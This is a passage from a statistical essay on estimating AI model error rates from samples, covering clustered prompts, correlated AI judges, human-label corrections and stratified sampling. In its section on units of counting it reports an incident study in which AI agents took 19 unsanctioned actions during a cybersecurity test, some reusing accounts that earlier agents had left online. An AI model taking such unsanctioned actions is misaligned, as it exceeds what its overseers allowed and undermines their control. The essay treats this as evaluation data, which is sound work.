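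The table's figures are for independent prompts. Kaur points out that test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and uses the design effect to calculate that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual number. Like Madden and Hughes, Kaur treats the design effect as an approximation and prefers the beta-binomial model. With ten prompts per template and the same ρ, that model raises the 299 prompts in the table to about 430. Multiplying 299 by the design effect would give about 570.

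### What developers report

To interpret a sample with no errors, a reader needs to know what the developer counted and how the counts depend on each other. Kaur illustrates this with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

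Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, including the unit of counting, the number of responses per prompt and ρ. Developers would also report two upper bounds on the error rate, an exact one that ignores clusters and one from a model that allows for them. They may either estimate ρ from the test or give an upper limit for it. If there are no errors in the test, they can't estimate ρ, so they would need to justify an upper limit with other data.

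In a preliminary review of nine documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found none that reported the dependence between results. Only one result in the nine documents gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact number of trials. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review doesn't cover what developers have reported since.

### Checking a few claims in a long output

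A reviewer who has time to check only some of the claims in one long output, such as a research summary, may also want to know whether the whole output is free of errors. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) analyses this case. Suppose a summary makes 40 claims, two of them wrong, and she checks five at random. She misses both errors if they are among the 35 claims she doesn't check, which happens with probability (35/40) × (34/39), or about 76%.

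How much she should trust a summary that passes depends on how many summaries are reliable to begin with. If half have no errors and the other half have two each, then 57% of those that pass are reliable:

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.57.

Before the check, she would have said 50%.

A pass is less informative for longer outputs if the number of errors stays the same. Bańka and Chudziak found that when unreliable outputs had two wrong claims and a reviewer checked five claims, 22% of the unreliable outputs passed if they contained ten claims, and 88% if they contained 80. The share of passing outputs that were reliable fell from 82% to 53%. To keep that share at 80% or more, a reviewer would need to check five of ten claims, or 40 of 80. The share falls less if errors grow in proportion to length. When a fifth of the claims in unreliable outputs were wrong, it fell only from 82% to 76%.

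These percentages come from simulations. Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial outputs from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims already labelled as supported or not, and repeated the main test with a similar collection, FEVER. The simulated reviewer drew claims at random and never made a mistake, so the results were bound to match the formula closely. They confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real summaries. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they didn't test outputs from language models and that errors in real outputs may be correlated.

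Correlation could make errors easier or harder for a reviewer to catch. If errors gather in a few summaries, each of those summaries contains more of them, so a check is more likely to find one. In the simulations with 80 claims and five checks, unreliable outputs passed 88% of the time when they had two wrong claims and 72% when they had five. But if the errors within a summary gather in one passage, a reviewer who reads only one passage is more likely to miss them. Suppose the 40 claims fill eight paragraphs of five, and both errors are in the same paragraph. A reviewer who checks one paragraph at random will miss them 88% of the time, compared with 76% for five claims drawn at random from the whole summary.

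### When a clean sample is strong evidence

Kaur objects to the view that clean safety tests are close to worthless. Finding no harmful outputs would be surprising if they were common, so it is evidence that they are not. Finding none in 520 independent prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by nearly 14.

Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts, this is true when the higher of the two rates is above 0.13%. But when it is above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because we would expect more than one at the higher rate. So a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between 0.13% and about 0.27%.

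The reviewer can use the same method to ask whether her model has any hard types. Suppose her model is either the one in the example, with its 5% error rate, or a better one that fails 1% of the time on every type. The better model would give 200 correct outputs about 13% of the time, however she drew them. A sample with no errors multiplies the odds that she has the better model by about 3,800 if she drew the outputs one by one, but by only about 1.5 if she checked four whole batches.

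Four clean batches are still strong evidence against errors that are common across all types of output. If every output had a 5% chance of failing, whatever its type, four batches would all be clean only 0.0035% of the time, the same as for 200 outputs drawn one by one. But four clean batches are weak evidence against errors confined to certain types. If hard types fail 41% of the time and other types never fail, four clean batches show with 95% confidence only that at most 53% of all batches are hard. With 200 clean outputs drawn one by one, the limit is 3.6%.

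Some measured failures are concentrated in this way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran safety prompts three times each on several models. The least safe model failed in about 32% of its responses, yet roughly two thirds of its prompts produced no failures in three runs. If all its responses had been equally likely to fail, only about 32% of the prompts would have had none. A tester who ran one random prompt three times on that model would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no failures.

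## When is the estimated error rate itself wrong?

Checking four whole batches gives a sampled error rate with a large standard error, but the average over many draws is still the true rate of 5%. Drawing more batches reduces the standard error. A biased method gives the wrong rate even on average, and checking more outputs only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. Bias can come from the list of outputs, the unit the reviewer counts, the checker, or the reviewer's own repairs, and she usually can't detect it from her results.

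### Right on average, usually too low

A draw of four batches gives a rate near 1% about 65% of the time and usually 11% or more the rest of the time. The distribution of these rates is skewed, with many low results and a few very high ones that bring the average up to 5%. Rates from simple random samples of 200 are much less skewed. About 45% of these samples give a rate below 5%, 42% give one above it, and the rest give exactly 5%.

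Skew turns into bias if people treat high results differently from low ones. Suppose the reviewer accepts any rate up to 5%, but suspects a fluke if the rate is higher, so she draws four new batches and reports the second result instead. About 65% of the time she keeps the first result, which in those cases averages 1%. The rest of the time she reports the second, which averages 5%. Her reported rates then average only 2.4%. Averaging the two results whenever she redraws would raise that only to 3.7%. To avoid the bias, she has to choose the number of batches before she sees any results.

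### Inputs missing from the list

A log that leaves out one of the two hard types has an error rate of 3.1% instead of 5%. The bias is the missing share of outputs multiplied by the difference between the two error rates:

0.05 × (3.1% − 41%) ≈ −1.9 percentage points.

Leaving a type of output out of the sample doesn't bias the estimated error rate if that type fails exactly as often as the rest. The reviewer can't know whether it does without seeing some of its outputs, but she can work out the range of possible error rates if she knows how much is missing. With 5% of the outputs unseen, the true rate must lie between about 3% (if none of them is wrong) and about 8% (if all of them are). She can narrow that range only by checking outputs from the missing part, though even a few chosen at random could help. She would have to weight them by their share of the work, because adding extra outputs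 from a hard type to the sample without weighting them would push the estimated rate too high.

A test can also cover the right subjects but ask its questions in the wrong format. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, of which 305 were multiple-choice and the rest required written answers. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on the written answers.

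A law firm that saw only the multiple-choice results might expect a model to make one error in ten when writing advice. The written score of 0.45 measures something different from the multiple-choice score, so it doesn't mean that 55% of the written answers were wrong. But only about half of the legal rules that the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rules or nonexistent. The multiple-choice questions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the written ones, so they would have helped the firm choose a model, but they would also have led it to greatly overestimate the model's reliability.

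The estimated error rate may also be too high. Manrique and colleagues tested the models without internet access, so a firm whose system looks up the law before answering might see fewer errors than they did.

An error rate estimated from old questions can be too low if the model has already seen the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models for forecasts on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. All three were right with near certainty on 27% of the questions, which he flagged as probable leaks from the training data. When these questions were excluded, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242 (the score here is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better).

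The leak probably accounts for only part of that change, because the filter also removes questions that the models found easy. Human forecasters made their predictions before the events were settled, yet their score also worsened without the flagged questions, from 0.084 to 0.100. Kaur lists representative test inputs as a requirement separate from sample size, and a thousand more old questions would not have helped here.

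### Prompts, responses or runs?

Changing the unit of an error rate can change the rate, even when the outputs and the standard stay the same. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that in Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2, four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2%, drew a harmful response. If the model had answered each prompt five times, and one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the same four prompts would have produced between four and 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2% of responses.

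In the invented example, the reviewer could run every input five times. The share of wrong responses would still be 5%. But the share of inputs with at least one wrong response would be

0.9 × (1 − 0.99⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.59⁵) ≈ 13.7%,

and it would rise to 26% with 20 runs, though the model would be no worse. The share of inputs that fail in most of their five runs is only 3.3%. A customer who sends a request once will care about the 5%. Someone who can keep trying until the model produces something harmful will succeed far more often, so the 13.7% or 26% describes that risk better. The 3.3% would suit a company that always runs the model five times and takes a majority vote.

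The reviewer can't convert one of these rates into another without knowing how errors cluster. If every response had the same 5% chance of being wrong, 22.6% of inputs would have at least one error in five runs, instead of 13.7%.

For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, the run is another possible unit. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes 19 unsanctioned actions by agents during a cybersecurity test. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and the actions came from ten of the runs. That makes 16 actions per 100 runs, but only 8% of runs had any. The 8% figure is easier to interpret, because AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity.

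The 8% combines seven models with very different rates. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (21%). One came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%), and none came from the other five models, out of 44. Weighting the models equally would give 3.4%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use.

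When clusters differ in size, the analyst must similarly choose whether to average over clusters or over outputs. Suppose the 20 hard batches held 140 outputs each and the 180 easy ones held 40, for the same total of 10,000. The average batch would have an error rate of 5%, but 12.2% of all outputs would be wrong because the hard batches are larger. If the hard batches held only five outputs each and the easy ones 55, the average batch rate would still be 5%, but only 1.4% of outputs would be wrong. The two averages agree when batch size is unrelated to error rate, even if the sizes vary widely.

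Unequal batches can also bias the estimate. Suppose the reviewer picks four batches at random from the version with large hard batches, checks every output in them and divides the number of errors by the number of outputs checked. Over many draws, her rates average about 9.0%, when the true rate is 12.2%. A draw that includes a hard batch contains more errors, but it also contains more outputs, and dividing by that larger number holds the rate down. The bias shrinks as she picks more batches. She can remove it by multiplying the errors she finds by 50, since she checked a fiftieth of the batches, and dividing by the 10,000 outputs in the log. That estimate is right on average but can vary more from draw to draw.

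### A checker with the same blind spots

All these calculations assume that the checker is always right. The checker is often another AI model, called a judge, because it can read far more than a person can. Anthropic's 2023 *Claude 2* announcement described an automated safety test whose results people regularly checked by hand. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for misleading behaviour.

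Now suppose the reviewer has an automated checker go through all 10,000 outputs. It never faults a correct output. It catches 90% of the scattered errors in the 18 easy types but only 30% of those in the two hard types, because it misreads the same inputs as the model. Scattered errors make up 0.9 of the 5 percentage points and errors in the hard types make up the other 4.1, so the checker reports

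0.9 × 0.9% + 0.3 × 4.1% ≈ 2.0%.

The 2.0% estimate has no sampling error, because the checker read everything. If the reviewer corrects for the checker's supposed 90% catch rate, she gets 2.0%/0.9, or about 2.2%, which is still less than half the true rate of 5%. The checker actually catches 41% of all errors, and she would have to divide by 0.41 instead to get about 5%.

Reviewing only the 204 outputs that the checker flagged won't reveal the problem. All of them are wrong, so the checker seems perfect, but the 296 errors it missed are among the outputs that nobody reviewed.

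A second model may share the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since a tempting wrong option will attract anyone who doesn't know the answer. But a checker that chooses the same wrong option will miss the error whatever the reason.

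Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might hope. On Helm, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more, and the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, the model being graded is right on 70%, and both are right on 65%. Both are then wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge wrongly accepts the model's answer on 9% of all questions. It also wrongly rejects the model's answer on the 5% of questions that the model got right and the judge got wrong. The model's apparent accuracy is 65% + 9% = 74%,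 so its error rate looks like 26% instead of 30%.

For a model better than its judge, the second effect can outweigh the first, because the judge can't recognise correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. These judges had to answer each question from their own knowledge. A checker with a reliable source document might share fewer of the model's errors.

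Studies find that judges also share errors with each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges. Putting this into the design effect formula, with judges in place of outputs, gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

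Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. At that level, the ten judges would be worth about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

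Spiro's three forecasting models had an average error correlation of 0.77, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made the same mistakes. He measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1. Three forecasters who all gave an event a 30% chance would have identical errors whatever happened, even if 30% was the best possible forecast.

Adding more checkers therefore helps little when they share blind spots. If five checkers each caught 30% of the errors in the hard types independently, together they would catch about 83%. If all five missed the same errors, together they would still catch only 30%, and their unanimous approval of the rest would wrongly suggest that those outputs were correct.

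Shared mistakes can also make a model look worse. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models made nearly all the errors that a cheaper, faster type of judge made confidently, and both types tended to mark work lower than human raters did. Possible causes include habits learned in training, overly literal reading of the marking rules and disagreement among the raters, but the data could not show which were responsible. If the raters disagreed, part of the apparent error may come from the human labels.

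### Correcting the rate with human labels

A person who labels some of the outputs can measure how often the checker is wrong. Let *s* be the share of errors that the checker catches and *f* the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. With a true error rate *p*, the checker will report

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example, *f* is zero and *s* is 0.41, so correcting the reported 2.0% gives 5%. Even a low false alarm rate can distort the estimate, because most outputs are correct. If the same checker also flagged 3.1% of correct outputs, it would report the right rate, 5.0%, but only by accident, since nearly 60% of the flagged outputs would be correct.

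The formula works only if *s* and *f* are accurate for the outputs the reviewer applies it to. If her labelled set contained only easy types, she would estimate *s* at 90% and get the wrong answer of 2.3%. She therefore has to label a random sample of the work, or weight the labelled outputs to match it. But a random sample of 200 outputs would contain only about ten errors, so her estimate of *s* would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

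She can make better use of the same 200 labels by estimating the checker's mistakes. She takes the checker's error rate for all 10,000 outputs and adds the average difference between the human label and the checker's verdict in her sample. On average, the checker will have missed about six errors in the sample, or 2.96%, so the estimate averages 2.04% + 2.96% = 5%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It doesn't require her to know which types are hard, and its standard error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the human labels alone. The standard error would have been only 0.5 points if the checker had caught 90% of the errors in every type, so its weakness on some types makes it much less useful even after the correction removes the bias.

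Clustering can also make the corrected rate wrong. If the person labelled four whole batches instead of 200 scattered outputs, the standard error would be about 4.4 percentage points. About 65% of the time, the four batches would include no hard type, and the corrected rate would be around 2.1%, nearly the same wrong figure as the checker's, despite the human labels.

The correction also depends on the model being checked. Suppose a company wants to replace the model in the example with a new one that is wrong 4% of the time, with all its errors scattered. The checker catches 90% of those errors and reports 3.6%, compared with 2.0% for the old model, so the better model looks worse. If the reviewer then corrects both rates using the old model's 41% catch rate, the gap widens, and the new model appears to be wrong 8.8% of the time and the old one 5%.

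*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper found that using the same correction for different models can rank them in the wrong order, even when the error bars are narrow. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's accuracy separately for every model it evaluates. This requires more human labels, but a comparison of two models has little value without them.

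Rewording the checker's instructions can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. A reviewer who edits the checker's prompt should therefore measure *s* and *f* again. Stable verdicts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings gets a perfect score for stability.

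Researchers often validate a judge by showing that it ranks models in the same order as human experts. In the study of Colombian law, the judge's ranking and the experts' were very similar. This supports using the judge to choose between models, but it is weak evidence that the estimated error rates are accurate. A judge that caught exactly 41% of every model's errors would rank all the models correctly even though it missed most of their errors.

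### Repairing the errors and checking again

Suppose a reviewer finds ten errors in a simple random sample of 200 outputs from a log of 10,000, an estimated error rate of 5%. If she corrects those ten outputs and checks the same 200 again, she finds an error rate of 0%, but the log still has about 490 errors, or 4.9%. The sample no longer represents the log because she corrected only the errors in the sample.

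Changing the prompt instead is better, because it can prevent errors that she never saw. But if she reuses the old sample, she will still underestimate the error rate. Suppose she checks four whole batches, one of which holds letters in Dutch and is full of errors. She rewrites the prompt until only 1% of Dutch letters have errors, runs the four batches again and finds an error rate of about 1%. The other hard type wasn't in her sample and the new prompt doesn't reduce errors there, so the true rate is now 3%.

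Rerunning only the failed inputs is even more misleading. In the example, an input that failed once has a 34% chance of failing again. If she changed nothing and reran the ten failed inputs, six or seven of them would come out right, so a useless repair would seem to have fixed most of the errors. Some of the other 190 inputs would fail if she reran them too, but she wouldn't see those failures.

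Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their own test after reviewers found serious faults. One fault was that the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always picked the first option would have scored perfectly. They rebuilt the test from published data and found new faults, such as items where the choice of instruction gave away the answer. Each fault had passed every check not designed to find it.

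To test whether the repair worked, the reviewer needs a new random sample drawn after it. She could also split her first 200 outputs at random, use one half to find faults, and leave the other half unread until the new prompt is ready. If she then fixes faults she finds in the second half, that half can't fairly test the new fixes. Either way, a modest improvement is hard to confirm. If she checks 200 outputs before the repair and 200 new ones after it, the difference between the two sampled rates has a standard error of about two points, which is as large as a drop from 5% to 3%.

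## How much precision does stratified sampling recover?

The reviewer can reduce her standard error by checking more outputs. She can also reduce it without extra checks if she knows something about each output beforehand. Suppose the log records the type of each input. She can then use the types as strata and decide how many outputs of each type to check.

In stratified sampling, she draws outputs at random from every stratum and weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the log.

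### Ten outputs of every type

Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the checks equals its share of the log. All 20 types are equally common, so she checks ten outputs of each.

In a simple random sample of 200, the number of outputs from the two hard types averages 20 but has a standard deviation of 4.2. Each extra hard output in place of an easy one raises the sampled error rate by 0.2 percentage points on average, so this variation contributes about 0.85 points to the standard error. If she checks ten outputs of each type, she always gets exactly 20 hard ones, and that contribution disappears. Only the luck of the draw within types remains. The within-type variance is 0.0331, as calculated earlier, so

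SE = √(0.0331/200) ≈ 1.29 percentage points,

compared with 1.54 for the simple random sample. She would have to draw 287 outputs one by one to do as well.

A stratified sample includes every type, so it is unaffected by the differences between types that made the sample of four whole batches so imprecise. Its design effect is 1 − ρ, or 0.70, compared with 15.9 for the four batches.

Proportional allocation therefore saves a fraction ρ of the checks, here 30%. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, describe the extreme case of "pure" strata, in each of which a model is always right or always wrong. One check per stratum would then give the exact error rate. Her gain is limited because the hard types in the example are far from pure, with 59% of their outputs correct.

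She can get the same standard error of 1.29 points without knowing the types if the log records batches. Each type fills ten batches, so drawing one output from each of the 200 batches gives her ten of every type. She can't measure the variation within a batch from a single output, but she can report the binomial standard error of about 1.5 points, which overstates her uncertainty.

### Neyman's rule

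Ten checks are more than she needs for an easy type, where nearly every output is correct, and too few for a hard type, where the results vary much more. To find the best split, let *W* be a stratum's share of the log, *S* the standard deviation of the scores in it, and *n*ₕ the number of outputs she checks there. In a stratum with error rate *r*, *S* is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), which is 0.099 for an easy type and 0.492 for a hard one. The variance of her weighted estimate is

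Var = Σ *W*²*S*²/*n*ₕ.

One more check in a stratum lowers this sum by *W*²*S*²/[*n*ₕ(*n*ₕ + 1)]. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, show that she reaches the best allocation by giving each check in turn to the stratum where it lowers the sum most. By the end, an extra check is worth about the same in every stratum, so *WS*/*n*ₕ is about the same everywhere. The number of checks in each stratum is therefore

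*n*ₕ = *n* × *WS*/Σ*WS*,

and the variance is (Σ*WS*)²/*n*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, and it now bears his name.

Under Neyman allocation, the reviewer checks about 35 outputs of each hard type and seven of each easy one, or about 71 hard outputs in all. Her standard error is

(0.9 × 0.0995 + 0.1 × 0.4918)/√200 ≈ 0.98 percentage points.

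If she used this allocation before and after a repair that cut one hard type's error rate to 1%, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, compared with about 2 points for simple random samples.

She doesn't need to know the exact error rates. If she suspects the two hard types and doubles their checks from 20 to 40, her standard error falls to 1.05 points. But if she suspects the wrong types and puts the 71 checks on two harmless ones, only about 14 remain for the hard types. Her standard error is then 1.50 points, and she loses nearly all the precision that stratification gained.

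| How she draws 200 outputs | Checks on hard types | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 20 | 1.54 | 200 |
| Proportional allocation | 20 | 1.29 | 287 |
| Double the checks on hard types | 40 | 1.05 | 430 |
| Neyman allocation | 71 | 0.98 | 494 |
| Extra checks on two harmless types | 14 | 1.50 | 211 |

With Neyman allocation, she also has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the log. She finds about 29 errors in the 71 hard outputs and one or two in the other 129. If she divides the total by 200, she gets an error rate of 15% instead of 5%, because hard types make up 35% of her sample but only 10% of the log. The correct calculation is 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1% = 5%. Proportional allocation is safer if someone else may later average the spreadsheet, because it makes both calculations give the same result.

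### What can strata be built from?

A reviewer can stratify by anything she knows about every output before checking. Most logs record the task, the language, the length of the input and the customer or document it came from. Length alone may help, since the models Cabrera and colleagues tested failed more often on longer maths problems. She can also use the model's confidence, if it reports any, or another model's prediction of which outputs are wrong.

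A poor choice of strata can make her estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the weighted average is right on average for any strata and any allocation fixed in advance, as long as she draws at random within each stratum and checks at least one output in each.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a range of image classification tasks. For each image, they predicted the probability that CLIP's answer was correct, using either CLIP's own confidence or that of a larger version of CLIP. They then sorted the images into ten strata by this probability using k-means, which groups similar numbers.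 They show that if the predicted probabilities are correct, the grouping that k-means is designed to find is the best one for proportional allocation.

Stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and about a fifth as many on Stanford Cars. It saved no labels on Dmlab Frames, because predicted performance largely overlapped for right and wrong answers. Strata based on predicted performance generally worked better than strata of images that the model represented similarly. A reviewer who can guess well which outputs are wrong will therefore probably gain more by stratifying on that guess than by topic.

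Proportional allocation consistently did at least as well as simple random sampling in these tests, but Neyman allocation sometimes did worse. On Pascal VOC 2007, it assigned too few labels to images that CLIP seemed almost certain to get right, although CLIP's results on them varied considerably. Neyman allocation became reliable when Fogliato and colleagues used the larger model's predictions, after adjusting them to match accuracy measured on a separate half of the data.

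### Tests on language models

CLIP chose from a fixed list of labels and gave a probability for each, which made its errors comparatively easy to predict. For models that write text, Liu, Liu and colleagues instead used a smaller model to predict each question's difficulty. They had the smaller model answer each question ten times and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning. They put the questions on which all ten answers agreed in one stratum and divided the rest into four strata of equal size.

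In simulations on four tests with known answers, this design needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30, with GPT-5.4 Nano predicting how difficult each question would be for GPT-5.4.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, they also separated the effect of the strata from that of the allocation. Proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error (which equals the variance when there is no bias) by only about 9%. Their approximation to Neyman allocation reduced it by 16%, and an allocation based on the true variances reduced it by 17%. With these strata, even knowing the true variances would therefore have saved only about a sixth of the labels.

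Their approximation is cautious because it adds 0.75 to each stratum's predicted standard deviation before allocating the labels. The predicted standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 0.5, so, apart from rounding, no stratum can get more than 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times as many checks per output as another. In the invented example, Neyman's own rule gives hard types about five times as many checks as easy ones.

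*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, provides good evidence for such caution. It used human judgments that other researchers had already collected. Three data sets recorded which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and a fourth recorded whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems followed from the evidence they cited. The researchers treated all these judgments as unknown, revealed a quarter of them at a time and compared each estimate with the full result.

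The experiments used ten strata based on an automatic judge's scores, built separately within each task group where the data had them. With proportional allocation, the strata reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% on the preference data, and by about two thirds for one of the question-answering systems. To check that the gain came from the scores, the experiments also used strata built from randomly shuffled scores, and the gain disappeared.

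They then moved labels towards strata where the judge's probabilities implied more variation. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The system with the largest reduction had no variation in its five lowest strata, so labels there had been wasted. For the system with the largest increase, the judge gave answers in the top stratum a probability close to 1 of being good, but people had approved only 77% of them. The rule relied on the judge's probabilities and cut that stratum from 25 labels to five.

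The problem was that the judges were overconfident. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the error rose in 26 of 27 cases when they made the judges' probabilities more extreme, and fell in 20 when they made them more moderate.

They also found that an allocation that gives more precise estimates for most systems can still make it harder to identify the best one. With 250 labels per system, the unequal allocation identified the best system in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. A company choosing between models should therefore test how often its sampling plan identifies the best one.

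Given these results, proportional allocation is the sensible default. A reviewer who has reason to suspect certain types can add some checks there, as in the table's 40-check row, but should be reluctant to take checks away from types that merely look safe.

### Learning where results vary

The reviewer could also use the first part of her sample to find out which types need more checks. Kumar and Raj describe the simplest version, in which she checks a few outputs in every stratum, estimates each stratum's variance and allocates the remaining checks by Neyman's rule. They point out that a small first round gives poor estimates, while a large one uses up checks that she could have allocated better.

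If she checks two outputs of each type, both outputs of a hard type will be correct 35% of the time. She would then estimate that type's variance as zero, and Neyman's rule would give it no further checks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise in the variance estimates can make Neyman's rule less precise than an even split.

Yu and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin to each stratum's estimated variance. The margin is large for strata with few checks and shrinks as checks accumulate, so the reviewer returns to a type of output that has shown no errors in only two checks. They prove that not knowing the true stratum variances adds at most order *k* log *n*/*n*² to the variance of the overall estimate, for *k* strata and *n* checks. The overall variance falls more slowly, as 1/*n*, so the added part becomes relatively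 small in a large sample.

On an image classifier, with ten equal strata based on the classifier's confidence, the method was much more precise than uniform sampling when labels were few, but the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. In simulated data, a version without the margin did worst of all the methods because it committed too early to a single stratum. *TS-Neyman* handles the same uncertainty by repeatedly drawing plausible variances at random and choosing the next stratum as if they were true.

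Adaptive sampling can also bias the estimate. Suppose she checks two outputs of every type, stops if both are correct and otherwise checks 30 more of that type. If she then averages all the checked outputs within each type and applies the weights, her estimated error rate for the whole log averages 2.8% instead of 5%. The estimate is too low because the extra checks dilute an unlucky early error, while a type whose first two outputs happen to be correct gets no more checks and is counted as error-free.

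She can avoid the bias by drawing some outputs of every type in the second round and using only those to estimate the part of the log she left unchecked in the first. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that, with proportional allocation in both rounds, this method had a mean squared error about 19% higher than averaging all the same outputs.

In their tests, the simple average often had the smaller error even when the first round determined the allocation, but its bias reached an estimated 1.8 percentage points. For the 19 question-answering systems, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. An allocation halfway between the one based on the first round and the one based on the judge's scores had a smaller error than the scores alone for 17 of the 19 systems. Its intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, which makes it a poor choice for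 a reviewer who mainly wants a reliable margin of error.

### Adding an automatic checker

The difference estimator described earlier combines an automatic checker's verdicts on the whole log with human labels on a sample. Machine learning researchers have developed the same idea under the name "prediction-powered inference". In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction separately in each stratum and rely less on the checker in strata where it agrees poorly with people. They prove that, for large samples, the variance of an estimated average is no greater than it would be without strata.

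In the invented example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.2 points when the reviewer draws the 200 human labels one by one. Drawing them in proportion from every type lowers it to 1.0. If she applies Neyman's rule to the checker's mistakes instead of the model's, she puts about 123 labels on the hard types and the standard error falls to 0.52 points, about half of what she could get with either the strata or the checker alone.

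She can gain that much only because the checker is much worse on some types than on others, and she knows which types those are. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a smaller gain. Using different sampling rates in two strata reduces the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%, even when the judge predicts human ratings very well in one stratum and badly in the other.

Using the same information for both the strata and the correction also adds little. After Liu, Zou and colleagues built ten strata from a judge's scores, the best possible linear correction from those scores reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Outputs in the same stratum have nearly the same score, so the score can't explain much of the remaining variation. In the invented example, she benefits from both because the strata come from the input types and the correction comes from the checker.

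### Groups found by searching for failures

If the reviewer has no list of input types, she can look for groups of similar failures, which earlier evidence suggests exist, and use them as strata. Researchers call a group on which a model does badly an "error slice" and the search for such groups "slice discovery".

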